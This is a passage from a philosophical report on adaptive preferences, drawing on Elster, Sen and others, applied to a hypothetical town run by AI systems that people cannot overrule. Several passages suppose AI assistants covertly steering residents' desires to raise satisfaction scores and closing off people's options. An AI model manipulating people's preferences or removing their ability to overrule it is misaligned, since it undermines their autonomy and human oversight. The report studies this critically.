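# Adaptive preferences and human contentment under AI management

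## What is being asked about contented people under AI management

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person holds because other options are, or seem, closed to her. A woman whose family will never let her study may come to say that studying does not interest her, and mean it. The philosophers Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the idea from the 1980s on, while asking how much the satisfaction of people with few options should count when others judge how they live. The same difficulty arises with advanced AI, because one future that people describe is comfortable but leaves humans very little to decide. In this report, "AI management" means that future, in which AI systems make the main decisions about people's lives and people cannot overrule them.

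In a hypothetical town under AI management, the systems assign housing and jobs, choose between medical treatments, settle disputes between neighbours and decide what gets built. They do all this well. The clinics have no queues, the streets are safe at night, and nobody has gone short of food or heating for twenty years. Residents may object to a decision, and the systems occasionally change one after an objection, but no vote, court or official can overrule them. A yearly survey asks all adults how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, from 0 to 10, and nearly all of them answer 8.

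We assume that the residents answer sincerely, without fear of whoever reads the answers, and that no minority is miserable despite the good average, though any actual town would be messier on each of these points. The 8 therefore reflects real contentment, meaning a person's own favourable judgement of, or feeling about, how her life is going. Strictly, the survey question is about the judgement, so a resident could rate her life an 8 in a week when she feels rotten.

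### Butler's domestic animals and Minsky's pets

The idea that people might live contentedly under machines is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, who signed himself Cellarius. Butler applied Darwin's theory, then less than four years old, to machinery. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that one day man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off that way than in their present wild state, because owners on the whole treat their animals kindly and give them whatever experience shows to be good for them. He also thought the machines would have a motive for kindness, since they would need people to feed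 them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler partly undermines this last point by allowing that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own.

Butler then reverses his position in the letter and calls for war to the death against every machine. He argues that if readers object that this is impossible, their objection proves that the servitude has already begun and that people are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, as the same letter describes the human race as longing to see "a fertile union between two steam engines".

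Butler does not discuss how the domesticated humans would feel. His letter uses the word "contentment" only for the machines, which will want nothing and regret nothing. His claim that people would be better off rests entirely on how well the machines would look after them. He reworked the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which some people expect to be better off under the machines and therefore "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future". On the face of it, a future could be both better for the people in it and dishonourable.

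The best-known modern version is a remark attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in a November 1970 Life magazine article. The article, Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, was about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach imagined a computer in charge of a country's economy or nuclear defences that came to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. He then quoted Minsky as saying that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

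It is doubtful that Minsky said it. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected the evidence against Darrach's reporting. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers on the robot, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". According to one history of the field, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him in the article. In a later interview he called a quotation "made up". But the specific denials that Muehlhauser reports concern a different passage, the forecast of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. None of the denials he reports mentions the sentence about pets, and he leaves open whether anyone still has a copy of the rebuttal.

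Adding to the confusion, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2001 column in American Heritage, credits Minsky with a bleaker line from 1967, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." Darrach attributed the 1970 remark to Minsky, who repudiated at least part of the article, and nobody has shown that he accepted this remark. People have continued to quote it anyway. The philosopher Robert Sparrow opens *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) with it, and goes on to argue that the pets of kind owners are still pets.

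### Three ways to arrive at an 8

Pets make a confusing comparison because a well-kept dog may be content for several reasons at once. It gets the food and company it wants. It may have given up scratching at a door that never opens. Breeders have also shaped what dogs want over thousands of years. It helps to separate these reasons when considering people, using three residents of the town as examples.

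Ruth wanted a warm flat near her daughter and a competent clinic long before the AI systems took over. The systems supplied both, and her desires have not changed.

Tomas wanted to run a bakery. The AI systems that allot all the shop premises in town turned him down four times and told him, truthfully, that a fifth application would also fail. He no longer wants a bakery, and says that bakers get up at three in the morning and have no life. His new preference is adaptive, and he could have formed it in two ways. One is the unconscious process that Elster named sour grapes, after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The other is character planning, in which Tomas deliberately changes his desires to fit his circumstances.

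Ines used to want to move to the coast, and the systems would have arranged the move within a week. But they predicted that she would be easier to look after where she was. Over two years, the assistant she talks to mentioned the sea less and vegetable gardens more, and introduced her to gardeners she liked. Now she wants to stay and grow beans. This is preference shaping, in which one agent changes another's desires. Unlike Tomas's options, hers stayed open the whole time.

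All three write 8 on the form. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know what each wanted earlier and why it changed, but the survey has no questions about either. Widening the option set (the things a person could actually do or have if she chose them) would help a little. If the systems offered Tomas a shop, he might accept eagerly, and that would reveal something about his present satisfaction. The same test is useless for Ines because the coast was always an option for her.

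Real cases will often be mixtures. Suppose the systems refused Tomas because they predicted that he would soon stop minding. Then they closed the option to change what he wants, and his case partly involves preference shaping. Or suppose the systems first steer people towards pleasures that are easy to provide and then provide them lavishly. Those residents could truthfully say that they get everything they want, just as Ruth does.

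Children are a harder case still, because a child like Ruth's granddaughter, who was born in the town, has no earlier desires to compare with her present ones. The comparison has to be with what she would have wanted if the systems had not influenced her upbringing. There may be no definite answer to that, because every upbringing forms desires, and without the systems somebody else would have influenced hers.

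For the same reason, shaping someone's preferences is not necessarily wrong. Parents and teachers do it constantly, and a human friend might have talked Ines into gardening with no harm done. But the friend would not also control her housing, job and medical care, or be judged by how satisfied she says she is. A manager judged by reported satisfaction can raise it by giving people more of what they want, or by getting them to want less or to want something easier to supply. The two would look identical from the survey results alone.

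### What "wellbeing" means

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, whatever she reports. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines it more technically as what is non-instrumentally good for someone, meaning good for her in itself and not only as a means to something else. The paper is about whether AI systems could have wellbeing, but it uses the theories that philosophers apply to people (hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective lists).

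Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. If hedonism is right, the 8 matters as evidence of how the residents' days feel to them, and it could be poor evidence if they judge their lives by some other standard when they fill in the form.

According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. "Satisfaction" here means that what she wanted has happened, whether or not she feels satisfied. Tomas is an awkward case for this theory because he no longer wants a bakery, so he has no present desire for one that could go unmet. Philosophers disagree about whether desires that a person has dropped still count.

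The informed-desire theory corrects the simpler version by counting only what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought about them clearly. Whether Ines's wish to stay in town counts would then depend largely on whether she would still have it after learning how she came to have it. If she did, and nobody pressured her while she thought it over, she would have given her desire reflective endorsement.

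Objective list theories hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Common examples are friendship, knowledge and achievement. Some lists also include running one's own life, and the town would score badly on that item no matter how high the residents' answers were. The town might score very well on a list that included only friendship, health and knowledge.

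Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that on all the major theories, a person's welfare depends at least partly on her mental life. The residents' mental lives therefore matter on any of these theories, though a number on a form may or may not reflect them accurately.

### What "dignity" means

People who object to the town would probably reach for the word "dignity", and they could mean at least three things by it.

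One sense of dignity is a status that every person has, which grounds claims on others and does not depend on how the person feels. A sleeping man has it, and so does a man who thinks himself worthless. Other people cannot take it away, even when they fail to respect it. An objector using this sense might argue that adults are owed a say over the decisions that govern their lives, and that the AI systems withhold it.

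Self-respect is a person's own recognition that she has that standing. Unlike the standing itself, it can grow, shrink or disappear. A resident who has come to think it absurd for someone like her to question the systems may have lost some self-respect, perhaps while remaining cheerful. Another resident may be just as powerless and still believe that the systems owe her reasons.

The remaining sense of dignity concerns decent conditions of life. People usually mean this when they talk about a dignified old age, with enough to eat, privacy, clean sheets, and care that does not humiliate. The town provides all of these, perhaps better than any human government has. A defender of the town who points to the clinics and an objector who points to the missing vote can therefore both be talking about dignity but using the word in different senses.

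### The two questions

One question about the town is whether the residents' contentment is evidence of their wellbeing. Evidence comes in degrees, so the question is how much more confident an outsider should be that their lives are going well after learning of the score of 8. The answer may differ between Ruth, Tomas and Ines. It may also depend on the theory of wellbeing, because the score is a sign of something different under each theory.

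The other question is whether contentment can answer a complaint about dignity or freedom. Suppose Ruth's brother visits from elsewhere and says that grown people should not live under a power they can never overrule. Ruth replies that she is happy. She might mean that her happiness shows the arrangement wrongs nobody. She might mean that she accepts the arrangement, so that any complaint was hers to make and she has waived it. Or she might grant that something is wrong but think the good clinics and safe streets are worth it. Each reply relies on her contentment in a different way, and a waiver in particular seems to require more than feeling happy.

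How well the residents live doesn't settle whether anyone may object on their behalf, though people often treat the two questions as one. Ruth's brother could agree that she has a better life than he does and still make his complaint, while someone who doubts that her life is going as well as she thinks could still hold that the systems have done her no wrong.

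## Elster's account of sour grapes

The case of Tomas and his bakery follows the pattern of the fable of the fox and the grapes. Jon Elster opens the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983) with La Fontaine's French version, in which the fox says that the grapes are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine then asks whether that was not better than complaining.

Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fable against utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge a policy by the total wellbeing it produces, and the ones he had in mind measured wellbeing by how far people get what they want. On that measure, the fox loses nothing if a farmer fences him out, because he already thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he could not have them. In his 1982 essay of the same name, a slightly different version of the chapter, Elster starts by asking why the options people get should depend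 on their wants, if those wants may already have been determined by the options they have.

Elster's explanation of the fox is psychological. People find it very hard to live with wanting many things they cannot possibly have, so they relieve the tension by dropping some of the wants, without choosing to. Elster describes this as a causal process that goes on "behind my back" and is regulated by something like a drive. Psychologists have looked for the process in the laboratory, with mixed results. Elster relied mostly on history, literature and invented cases, and he spent much of the chapter distinguishing sour grapes from other processes that leave people wanting roughly what they have.

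### What sour grapes is not

A fox engaged in character planning would be acting on a desire about his own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster suggests that people who adapt unconsciously tend to run down what they cannot have, and to adapt too far, ending up meeker than their situation requires. People who plan their characters tend instead to build up what they can have. A man in an imperfect marriage, for example, might dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down, or he might cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Elster concedes that an observer can generally tell the two processes apart only by looking at how the desire formed. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he admits that his earlier work was too enthusiastic about people's power to choose their own characters.

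Learning from experience can also look like adaptation. A farm labourer who dreads the city moves there and comes to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have resigned himself to it. Elster proposes sending him back to the farm. If he learned something, he should still prefer the city, because he keeps that knowledge, but if he merely got used to the city, he should come to prefer the farm again. Elster says the test is imperfect because addictions can be irreversible too. The distinction still matters for the town, where a former member of the housing committee might discover, once the AI systems abolished it, that she had always hated the meetings. Her new contentment would then rest on better information than her old attachment did.

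Precommitment is the deliberate restriction of one's own options. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens, and some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave on a whim. In these cases the wants cause the restriction, which is why the two fit. Suppose the adults of the town once voted, freely and knowingly, to hand everything over to the AI systems for good. Elster would not object to their satisfaction merely because their wants fit their options, though he warns that a restriction can come to sustain the preference that led to it. Without the restriction, the voters might have changed their minds by now. The vote also doesn't explain the contentment of people born afterwards. Following the historian Paul Veyne, Elster similarly argues that even if the subjects of ancient rulers invented an ideology to justify their own oppression, it doesn't follow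 that they invented the oppression.

The last phenomenon Elster distinguishes from adaptive preferences is rationalisation, or wishful thinking, in which people change their beliefs but not their desires. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability. He still wants the job, but has a false belief about why he did not get it. If he decides instead that the top job is not worth having, he has changed what he wants. The fox in the fable seems to rationalise, because he says the grapes are unripe when they are ripe. If he had only lost his taste for grapes, he would not be mistaken about them. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, therefore calls the title case a slightly inaccurate illustration.

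### A worked example: from 6 to 9

Clara, another resident, could once either run her own affairs, with all the trouble that involved, or let the AI systems run them and be comfortable. She valued self-rule at 10 and comfort at 6, so she chose self-rule. Then the systems took over the whole town, and she no longer had the choice. Five years later, she values comfort at 9 and self-rule at 2.

| | Value she puts on self-rule | Value she puts on comfort | What she has |
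|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 10 | 6 | Self-rule, worth 10 to her |
| The week after | 10 | 6 | Comfort, worth 6 to her |
| Five years later | 2 | 9 | Comfort, worth 9 to her |

A yearly survey that began the week after the takeover would show her satisfaction rising from 6 to 9. She has gained no options in that time, and the whole rise comes from her rating the same comfortable life more highly than she used to. Someone who saw only the survey might well credit the clinics.

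Whether she is better off than before the takeover depends on which values are used to rate her life. Its rating fell from 10 to 6 by her old values but rose from 2 to 9 by her new ones. If she rates her life at each date by the values she holds at that date, it fell from 10 to 9.

These sums are valid only if a point means the same thing in both periods, which it may not. Philippe Mongin raises a version of this problem in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), a long critical study of Elster. He points out that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, which makes it difficult to distinguish marking one option up from marking another down. Clara might rate comfort at 9 because she has come to love it, or because she no longer has anything to compare it with.

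### The argument against utilitarianism

Elster used the Industrial Revolution to make his own argument. He compared life before industry (*x*), life in the early industrial towns (*y*), and life in a richer industrial society that shares its benefits more widely (*z*). Before industry arrives, people are satisfied with *x* and rank it above both others. Once they live in *y*, their wants grow, and they rank *z* above *y* and *y* above *x*. But they are so frustrated at not having *z* that total satisfaction is lower in *y* than it was in *x*.

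Elster then asks what a utilitarian should recommend. An ordinal utilitarian, who knows only how people rank the alternatives, can't decide, because *x* is better by the old rankings and *y* by the new ones. A cardinal utilitarian can add up amounts of satisfaction, and would say that people should have stayed in *x*. Elster finds this unacceptable. He denies that the smallest loss of satisfaction must always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy (roughly, having wants that are one's own). He says that nobody thinks governments should solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that it is no better if people tranquillise themselves by ceasing to want things.

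Clara moves in the opposite direction, from self-rule to contentment, and her case raises the same problem for the utilitarian. She ranks self-rule higher before the change and comfort higher after it, so the ordinal utilitarian can't recommend either. The cardinal utilitarian compares self-rule at 10 with comfort at 9 and opposes the takeover by one point. If Clara had adapted a little more and come to value comfort at 11, the same utilitarian would have supported the takeover, even though her options would be identical. It seems wrong that the takeover should become justified because she resigned herself to it more fully, and I think this is the core of Elster's objection.

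Elster acknowledged that his argument was incomplete. Frustration can come from exaggerated hopes as well as from new wants, and a utilitarian might reasonably refuse to count misery that rests on an irrational belief. Elster discussed a well-known finding that American soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Good prospects may have made them expect too much, or may have released them from adaptation, so that they began to want what they had previously given up on. Elster had replies to the utilitarian but said that he had "less than perfect confidence" in them.

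Mongin also objects that the argument requires people to rate conditions they have never lived in, and that it assumes villagers before the Industrial Revolution had a kind of premonition of the society to come. This is not a problem for Clara, who has tried self-rule, but it is for Ruth's granddaughter, who was born in the town. It is unclear what number the granddaughter could honestly put in the self-rule column, or whether the number would mean anything.

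### Giving the option back

Suppose the AI systems now offer Clara self-rule again. Elster holds that if a person wants to do something, is free both to do it and not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. Other "disreputable psychic mechanisms" might have shaped it, but not sour grapes. So the offer looks like a good way to test whether sour grapes shaped what Clara wants.

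If Clara accepts eagerly, her 2 evidently depended on the option being closed to her. Her earlier report of 9 may have been sincere, but it was a poor guide to what she would choose. On Elster's account, her preference really changed, and then changed back when her situation did. But Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), suspects that in many of Elster's examples the desire never left. In his view, people pretend to dislike what they can't have and rehearse its defects, then admit they wanted it all along when it becomes available.

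Her acceptance would not show that she had stopped adapting, either. Elster distinguishes release from adaptation, in which a person's wants no longer depend on her options, from readaptation, in which they adjust to a new set of options. Clara might come to love self-rule because she has it, much as she came to love comfort. For Elster, the clearest sign of release is that a person most wants something she cannot get. If Clara regained self-rule and complained that it did not go far enough, that would therefore be better evidence of release than if she were perfectly happy.

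A refusal is harder to interpret. She may have learned that self-rule was mostly paperwork and quarrels. She may have deliberately taught herself to love a quiet life. She may have grown so dependent on the systems that she can no longer imagine managing without them, which is closer to addiction than to learning. She may not believe the offer, in which case she does not know that she is free and Elster's test has not begun. Or, like Ines, she may want to stay because the systems influenced her. A preference that took five years to form also may not reverse as soon as the letter arrives. If she kept refusing for several years, after spells of living under self-rule, that would be much better evidence that sour grapes is not the explanation, though it would not rule out several of the others.

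Elster also proposes, "quite tentatively", a test that does not require anyone to reopen the option. Let *P*₁ be a person's strict preferences under one set of options and *P*₂ her strict preferences under another. Her preferences pass the test only if there is no pair *a* and *b* such that *a P*₁ *b* and *b P*₂ *a*. When her options change, a strict preference may become indifference, or indifference may become a strict preference, but no strict preference may reverse. In Elster's example, a man who is free would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. If he had only become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, while still ranking both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

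Clara fails the test because she strictly preferred self-rule and now strictly prefers comfort. She would have passed if she had raised comfort to 10 and left self-rule at 10, since she would then be at peace with what she has without despising what she lost. This is an attractive way to distinguish resignation from serenity, but the test is too broad. The woman who discovered that she hated the housing committee also reversed a preference, and she did so by learning something. Mongin notices that Elster's tests even give conflicting results for his favourite case, the industrial workers. They look autonomous by one test, because what they want most is out of reach, but fail the other, because they have reversed their ranking of *x* and *y*.

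### When someone else arranges the contentment

Elster's contrast between sour grapes and manipulation matters most for AI management. He takes it up through the political theorist Steven Lukes, who had suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster asks whether Lukes means that rulers deliberately implant convenient desires, or only that the desires of the ruled happen to suit the rulers and that this somehow explains why the ruled have them.

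Elster rejects both readings. Drawing again on Veyne, he argues that rulers' behavior can produce useful beliefs and values in their subjects, but only if the rulers are not trying to produce them. He counts subjects' inner lives among the states that are "essentially byproducts". His examples elsewhere in the book include naturalness and spontaneity, which people lose by aiming at them. As for the other reading, meek subjects are good for rulers, but that does not explain how the meekness came about. Elster's explanation is that meekness is good for the subjects, who would otherwise find their frustration unbearable. He therefore calls sour grapes endogenous, meaning that although the ruler restricts what subjects can have, the adjustment to those limits arises within the subjects themselves.

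Tomas fits this description, since nobody told him to think badly of bakers. Ines had no frustration to relieve, and her new desire came from her assistant, so her contentment is not sour grapes. A town could be full of contented people even if hardly any of them had adaptive preferences in Elster's sense.

Elster's doubts about deliberate manipulation, which bear on whether Ines is possible, concerned human rulers, most of whom had never spoken to the people they ruled. A system that talks to each resident every day, and can see which remarks have an effect, is not obviously under the same limits. Whether AI systems can shape preferences this way is an empirical question. The shaping could also happen without anyone intending it. Elster distrusted explanations that appeal to an outcome's benefits because, as Mongin explains, natural selection connects an organ's benefits with its existence,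 but the social sciences have no comparably general mechanism. Training could be such a mechanism. If developers train a system on satisfaction scores, they will reinforce whatever raises the scores, including preference shaping, and the benefit to the manager would then help explain why the shaping occurs.

Elster's main objection to utilitarianism applies fully to Ines. If satisfying wants cannot justify the set of options that produced them, it can hardly justify a manager who chose both the options and the wants. Holton points out in his preface to *Sour Grapes* that if people's preferences adapt without limit, whatever anyone does will satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy preferences gives no guidance. Human preferences do not actually adapt without limit, but a manager good enough at shaping them could get quite close to that extreme.

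The objection about autonomy also applies, and Elster is harsher about manipulation than about sour grapes. He says one can condemn the deliberate manipulation of wants "out of hand" on grounds of autonomy, and possibly of wellbeing too.

Elster's account of why resignation happens does not carry over to Ines. The best thing to be said for Tomas's change of heart is that it spares him some pain, but Ines had no pain to be spared. Elster's diagnostic signs are not much use with her either, because there is no reason to expect her to become excessively meek, speak ill of the sea, or change her mind when somebody reminds her that she could move. Elster was surely right that a large option set makes adaptation less likely, but it does not protect against a persuasive assistant.

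### What is wrong with adapting, if anything is

Elster objects to sour grapes because the resulting wants are not autonomous, but he admits that he cannot define autonomous wants. He can list mechanisms that undermine autonomy, but he does not claim that a want unaffected by any of them is therefore autonomous. Several philosophers have tried to fill this gap, and they identify different faults in these wants.

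In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, and argues that it does so through what he calls covert influence. An influence is covert if the person is necessarily unaware that it explains her preference. She has not decided for herself on a preference formed this way. Tomas, for example, could hardly go on despising bakeries while telling himself that he despises them because he was turned down four times. Colburn's account has the advantage of applying wherever the influence comes from, so it can cover Ines as well as Tomas.

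The word "necessarily" matters, though, because if the assistant could have told Ines openly what it was doing and she would have come to love gardening just the same, then its influence was secret but perhaps not covert in Colburn's sense. An objection to the secrecy would then need some other basis. Colburn also considers a man who fails to change his own desires and puts himself in the hands of an expert in covert techniques. The means are hidden from him, but he chose to have them used, and Colburn treats this as a form of character planning. A resident who asked her assistant to make her happier in town, by whatever method worked, would be in this man's position, but Ines made no such request.

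Luc Bovens looked instead at a person's reasons for her new ranking. As Colburn summarises his 1992 article, people with sour grapes change their preference between particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable, whereas people who plan their characters revise their reasons along with the ranking. Suppose Tomas says that he wouldn't want a bakery because of the early mornings, but would happily get up at three to run a dairy. His verdict on the bakery no longer fits his views about work in general. David Zimmerman objected that Bovens was wrong to focus on the content of preferences, and so overlooked important variants of adaptation. I think Ines's case shows why this worry is serious, because the assistant gave her plenty of reasons to like gardens, and her ranking and her reasons now agree perfectly.

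Zimmerman was also uneasy about Elster's own dividing line. Someone whose options have shrunk drastically may consciously set out to eliminate every desire that now makes her unhappy. Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation, and worries that Elster cannot distinguish it from the character planning that Elster admires. If Tomas had trained himself to stop caring about bread after the fourth refusal, he would have changed his desires consciously, but it would still be odd for the AI systems to cite his success in their favour.

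Other philosophers think Elster was too hard on adaptation. Tore Sandven, in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), denies that adjusting one's desires to what is possible fundamentally conflicts with being autonomous or rational. Donald Bruckner, whose defence of adaptive preferences Breakey takes up, asks whether a person could autonomously keep a preference, regardless of how she acquired it. He considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and taking it away from her now would do her real harm, despite the shabby origin of her preference.

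This seems right about Amy, and it may be right about Ines if she still chooses the beans after learning the whole story. But people examine their preferences using their other values, which the same process may also have changed. At the end of her five years, Clara will judge her comfortable life by values in which comfort scores 9 and self-rule scores 2, and she will endorse it. Before the takeover, she would have endorsed self-rule just as firmly. An observer can therefore learn most from reflective endorsement when the influence was narrow, as it was with Amy's tennis, and less when one agent has influenced nearly everything the person cares about.

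Breakey goes further than Bruckner and argues that fitting desires to the possible is often wise. He calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. Someone who wants what she cannot get suffers disappointment, fears for the future, finds the wanting itself painful, and wastes effort that her other projects need. Most people care about their own happiness, so most would approve of dropping such a desire if they thought about it. Breakey counts the process as Hellenistic even when it is largely unconscious, and here he disagrees with Elster. He sees many ordinary cases between the Stoic's years of training and the fox's blind drive, such as burning old photographs or telling oneself to grow up, and he sees no reason to deny that these are autonomous.

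He reserves the name "sour grapes" for the error of moving from "I would do well not to want this" to "this is not worth wanting". Tomas is sensible if he stops pining for a shop he will never have, but he makes this error if he decides that bakers have no life. Breakey also makes an exception for people who adapt without knowing what else could make them happy. He quotes the Stoic philosopher Epictetus on girls of fourteen who see that men value them only for pleasure and so place all their hopes in adorning themselves. Ruth's granddaughter, who has never met anyone who governed anything, may be in a milder version of their position.

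Epictetus had a further reason for giving up desires, which applies rather well to the town. He taught that whoever can grant or withhold what a person wants is her master, so anyone who wishes to be free should want nothing that depends on others. In the town, nearly everything depends on the AI systems. A resident who trained herself to want none of it would have made her happiness independent of them, which is a real achievement, but they would still decide where she lived.

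Breakey accepts that an adapted preference gives a person good reasons for her own choices but does not justify anyone in deciding which opportunities others should have, because her own situation made the preference sensible. Other people should respect the preference when they need her consent. If Tomas is now happy without a bakery, nobody should push one on him, but his happiness gives the AI systems no reason to turn down the next person who applies for the shop.

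## Sen and Nussbaum on desires adapted to deprivation

Elster and most of his critics want to know how Tomas came to stop wanting a bakery. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher writing about poverty in the same years, mostly did not need to know this. He wanted to find out how well off people were, and he doubted that their satisfaction was a reliable guide. A hungry man who says he is satisfied is still hungry, whether his satisfaction comes from sour grapes, prayer or a cheerful temperament.

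### The contented man who still needs help

In his Stanford University lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagined dividing money between two men. One is disabled and gets half as much utility (roughly, satisfaction) from any given income as the other, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian wants the largest total utility, so she may well give the pleasure-wizard more money.

Suppose, for example, that an income of *y* pounds gives the disabled man √*y* units of satisfaction and the pleasure-wizard 2√*y*, and there is £100 to divide. Total satisfaction is largest when an extra pound would add the same amount to either man's satisfaction, which happens when the wizard has £80 and the disabled man £20. Someone who wanted the two men to be equally satisfied would give the disabled man £80 and the wizard £20.

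Sen then supposes instead that the disabled man is no less satisfied than other people, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition, expects little and is delighted by a rainbow, or thinks he will be rewarded after death. In the example, this good cheer adds 7 units to his satisfaction, however much money he has. The person who wants equal satisfaction now splits the £100 about evenly. The utilitarian still gives him £20, because his cheerfulness doesn't change how much satisfaction an extra pound would give him. He has no special claim under John Rawls's theory of justice either, because Rawls compares people by their shares of "primary goods" such as income, liberties and opportunities, and this man has the same share as everybody else. But he still can't get about, and Sen thinks he has a claim to help with that.

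Sen concluded that the claim must rest on what he called basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, get enough nourishment, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the social life of the community. He and Nussbaum use "capability" to mean a real freedom to do or be something of value.

Of the explanations Sen offers for the man's good cheer, only the low expectations look much like adaptation. A man who was born cheerful has not adapted to anything, and Elster would not object to his desires. Sen's argument still applies to him, because its claim is only that his contentment does not reduce his need for help. The argument does not depend on there being anything wrong with his contentment, or on his being wrong about how his life is going. This last point matters because many disabled people say that outsiders underrate their lives.

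### What satisfaction measures

Sen returned to the subject in two Cambridge lectures, *The Standard of Living* (1985). Economists had used "utility" to mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or choice. He examined each of these both as the thing that makes a life good and as only a gauge of how good other things are.

Sen grants that happiness is valuable but thinks other things count too. He gives the example of a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. Sen finds it incredible that this man is doing well just because he is satisfied. A convinced hedonist could reply that if illness and overwork really don't make the man suffer, they are not so bad for him. Sen has no proof that she is wrong, though few people would want to agree with her.

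He has a better argument against using happiness as a gauge. He points out that a person can reasonably say she still values something but has learnt to be happy without it. Unlike the fox, she has not changed her mind about its value. Suppose a man always prefers a full meal to half a meal. In good years, a full meal gives him 8 units of satisfaction and half a meal would give him 5. After ten hungry years, half a meal gives him 9 and a full one would give him 10. His satisfaction has risen from 8 to 9, although he now eats half as much. None of his preferences has reversed, so he passes Elster's test, but anyone who relied on his satisfaction would think his situation had improved.

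Sen uses a similar set of rankings in reverse for a person who gets better goods but enjoys everything less than before. In both cases, ranking the person's goods by his own tastes gives the opposite answer to comparing his satisfaction. The town could guard against this fairly easily by using its yearly survey to find out which life people would prefer as well as how satisfied they are. The answers would reveal the discrepancy for the hungry man but not for Tomas and Ines, whose preferences have changed along with their satisfaction.

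Sen thinks that desires reflect what people value better than happiness does, but that hardship distorts them too. The "defeated and the downtrodden" lack the courage to desire things that luckier people desire with easy confidence, and if they don't want something, that may be because they have no hope of getting it. Suppose a landlord wants twenty things and gets fifteen, while his servant wants three and gets them all. The servant is doing better if we measure by the proportion of desires fulfilled. Sen accepts that desires are evidence, in some contexts, of what a person values, but he objects to using their strength to measure how well off people are, especially when comparing people. He would rather know what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection", which is close to what this report calls reflective endorsement.

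The distortion can also go the other way. In his 1979 lecture, Sen mentions people who need champagne and caviar to get the satisfaction that others get from a sandwich and beer. Similarly, a resident who remembered running the town might rate a life at 6 that her neighbours rate at 8, and her rating would be no better a measure than theirs.

Choices are hardly more useful for showing who is better off. Sen says that people choose some things for the sake of national pride or a great-aunt. Each person also chooses from her own set of options, which may differ from other people's.

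### Sen's remedy and its blind spot

Sen rejects possessions, as well as satisfaction, as a measure of how well people live. He describes two poor men, one of whom has more money and eats more but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Nobody would say that he has the higher standard of living. Sen therefore looks at what people manage to do and be, which he calls functionings, and at their ability to achieve these things, which he calls capabilities. He borrows Adam Smith's observation that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local custom, so the same capability requires more expensive clothes in some places.

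The contented people in Sen's examples are hungry, ill, beaten or destitute, and an observer can confirm this without asking how they feel. The same checks find none of these problems in the town, so his argument gives little reason to suspect that Ruth's 8 hides misery. But it does support looking beyond that number to what residents are able to do, including things nobody currently wants to do. An assessor would record that Tomas can't open a bakery, whether or not he minds.

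The assessor would find nothing wrong in Ines's case, because she could have moved to the coast at any time. Her wish to move shrank, but her capability to do so never did. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes a related weakness that capability theorists recognize. A person may have an option but believe that it isn't open to her, or that she ought not to take it. An assessor who respects people's choices will then mistake her refusal for a free choice. Adaptation can also affect the list of capabilities if the assessors let people decide democratically what goes on it. Residents who grew up in the town might draw up an otherwise good list that includes nothing about government.

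Robeyns cites some evidence that this happens. Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that, among those able to stay in full-time education at sixteen, whether they did so depended heavily on past deprivation and experiences of inequality. That fits adaptation, but it doesn't prove that the teenagers had scaled down their hopes, since some may have wanted to stay at school but felt obliged to start earning. David Clark reviewed work on developing countries, found only limited support for the adaptation argument, and thought the evidence was hard to interpret. Robeyns concludes in her LibreTexts chapter that adaptive preferences are real, but that researchers can easily find them where there are none.

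### Women who put up with less

Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach alongside Sen and added a definite list of capabilities, which he had declined to supply. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she draws on her visits to women in India, two of whom became standard examples in this debate.

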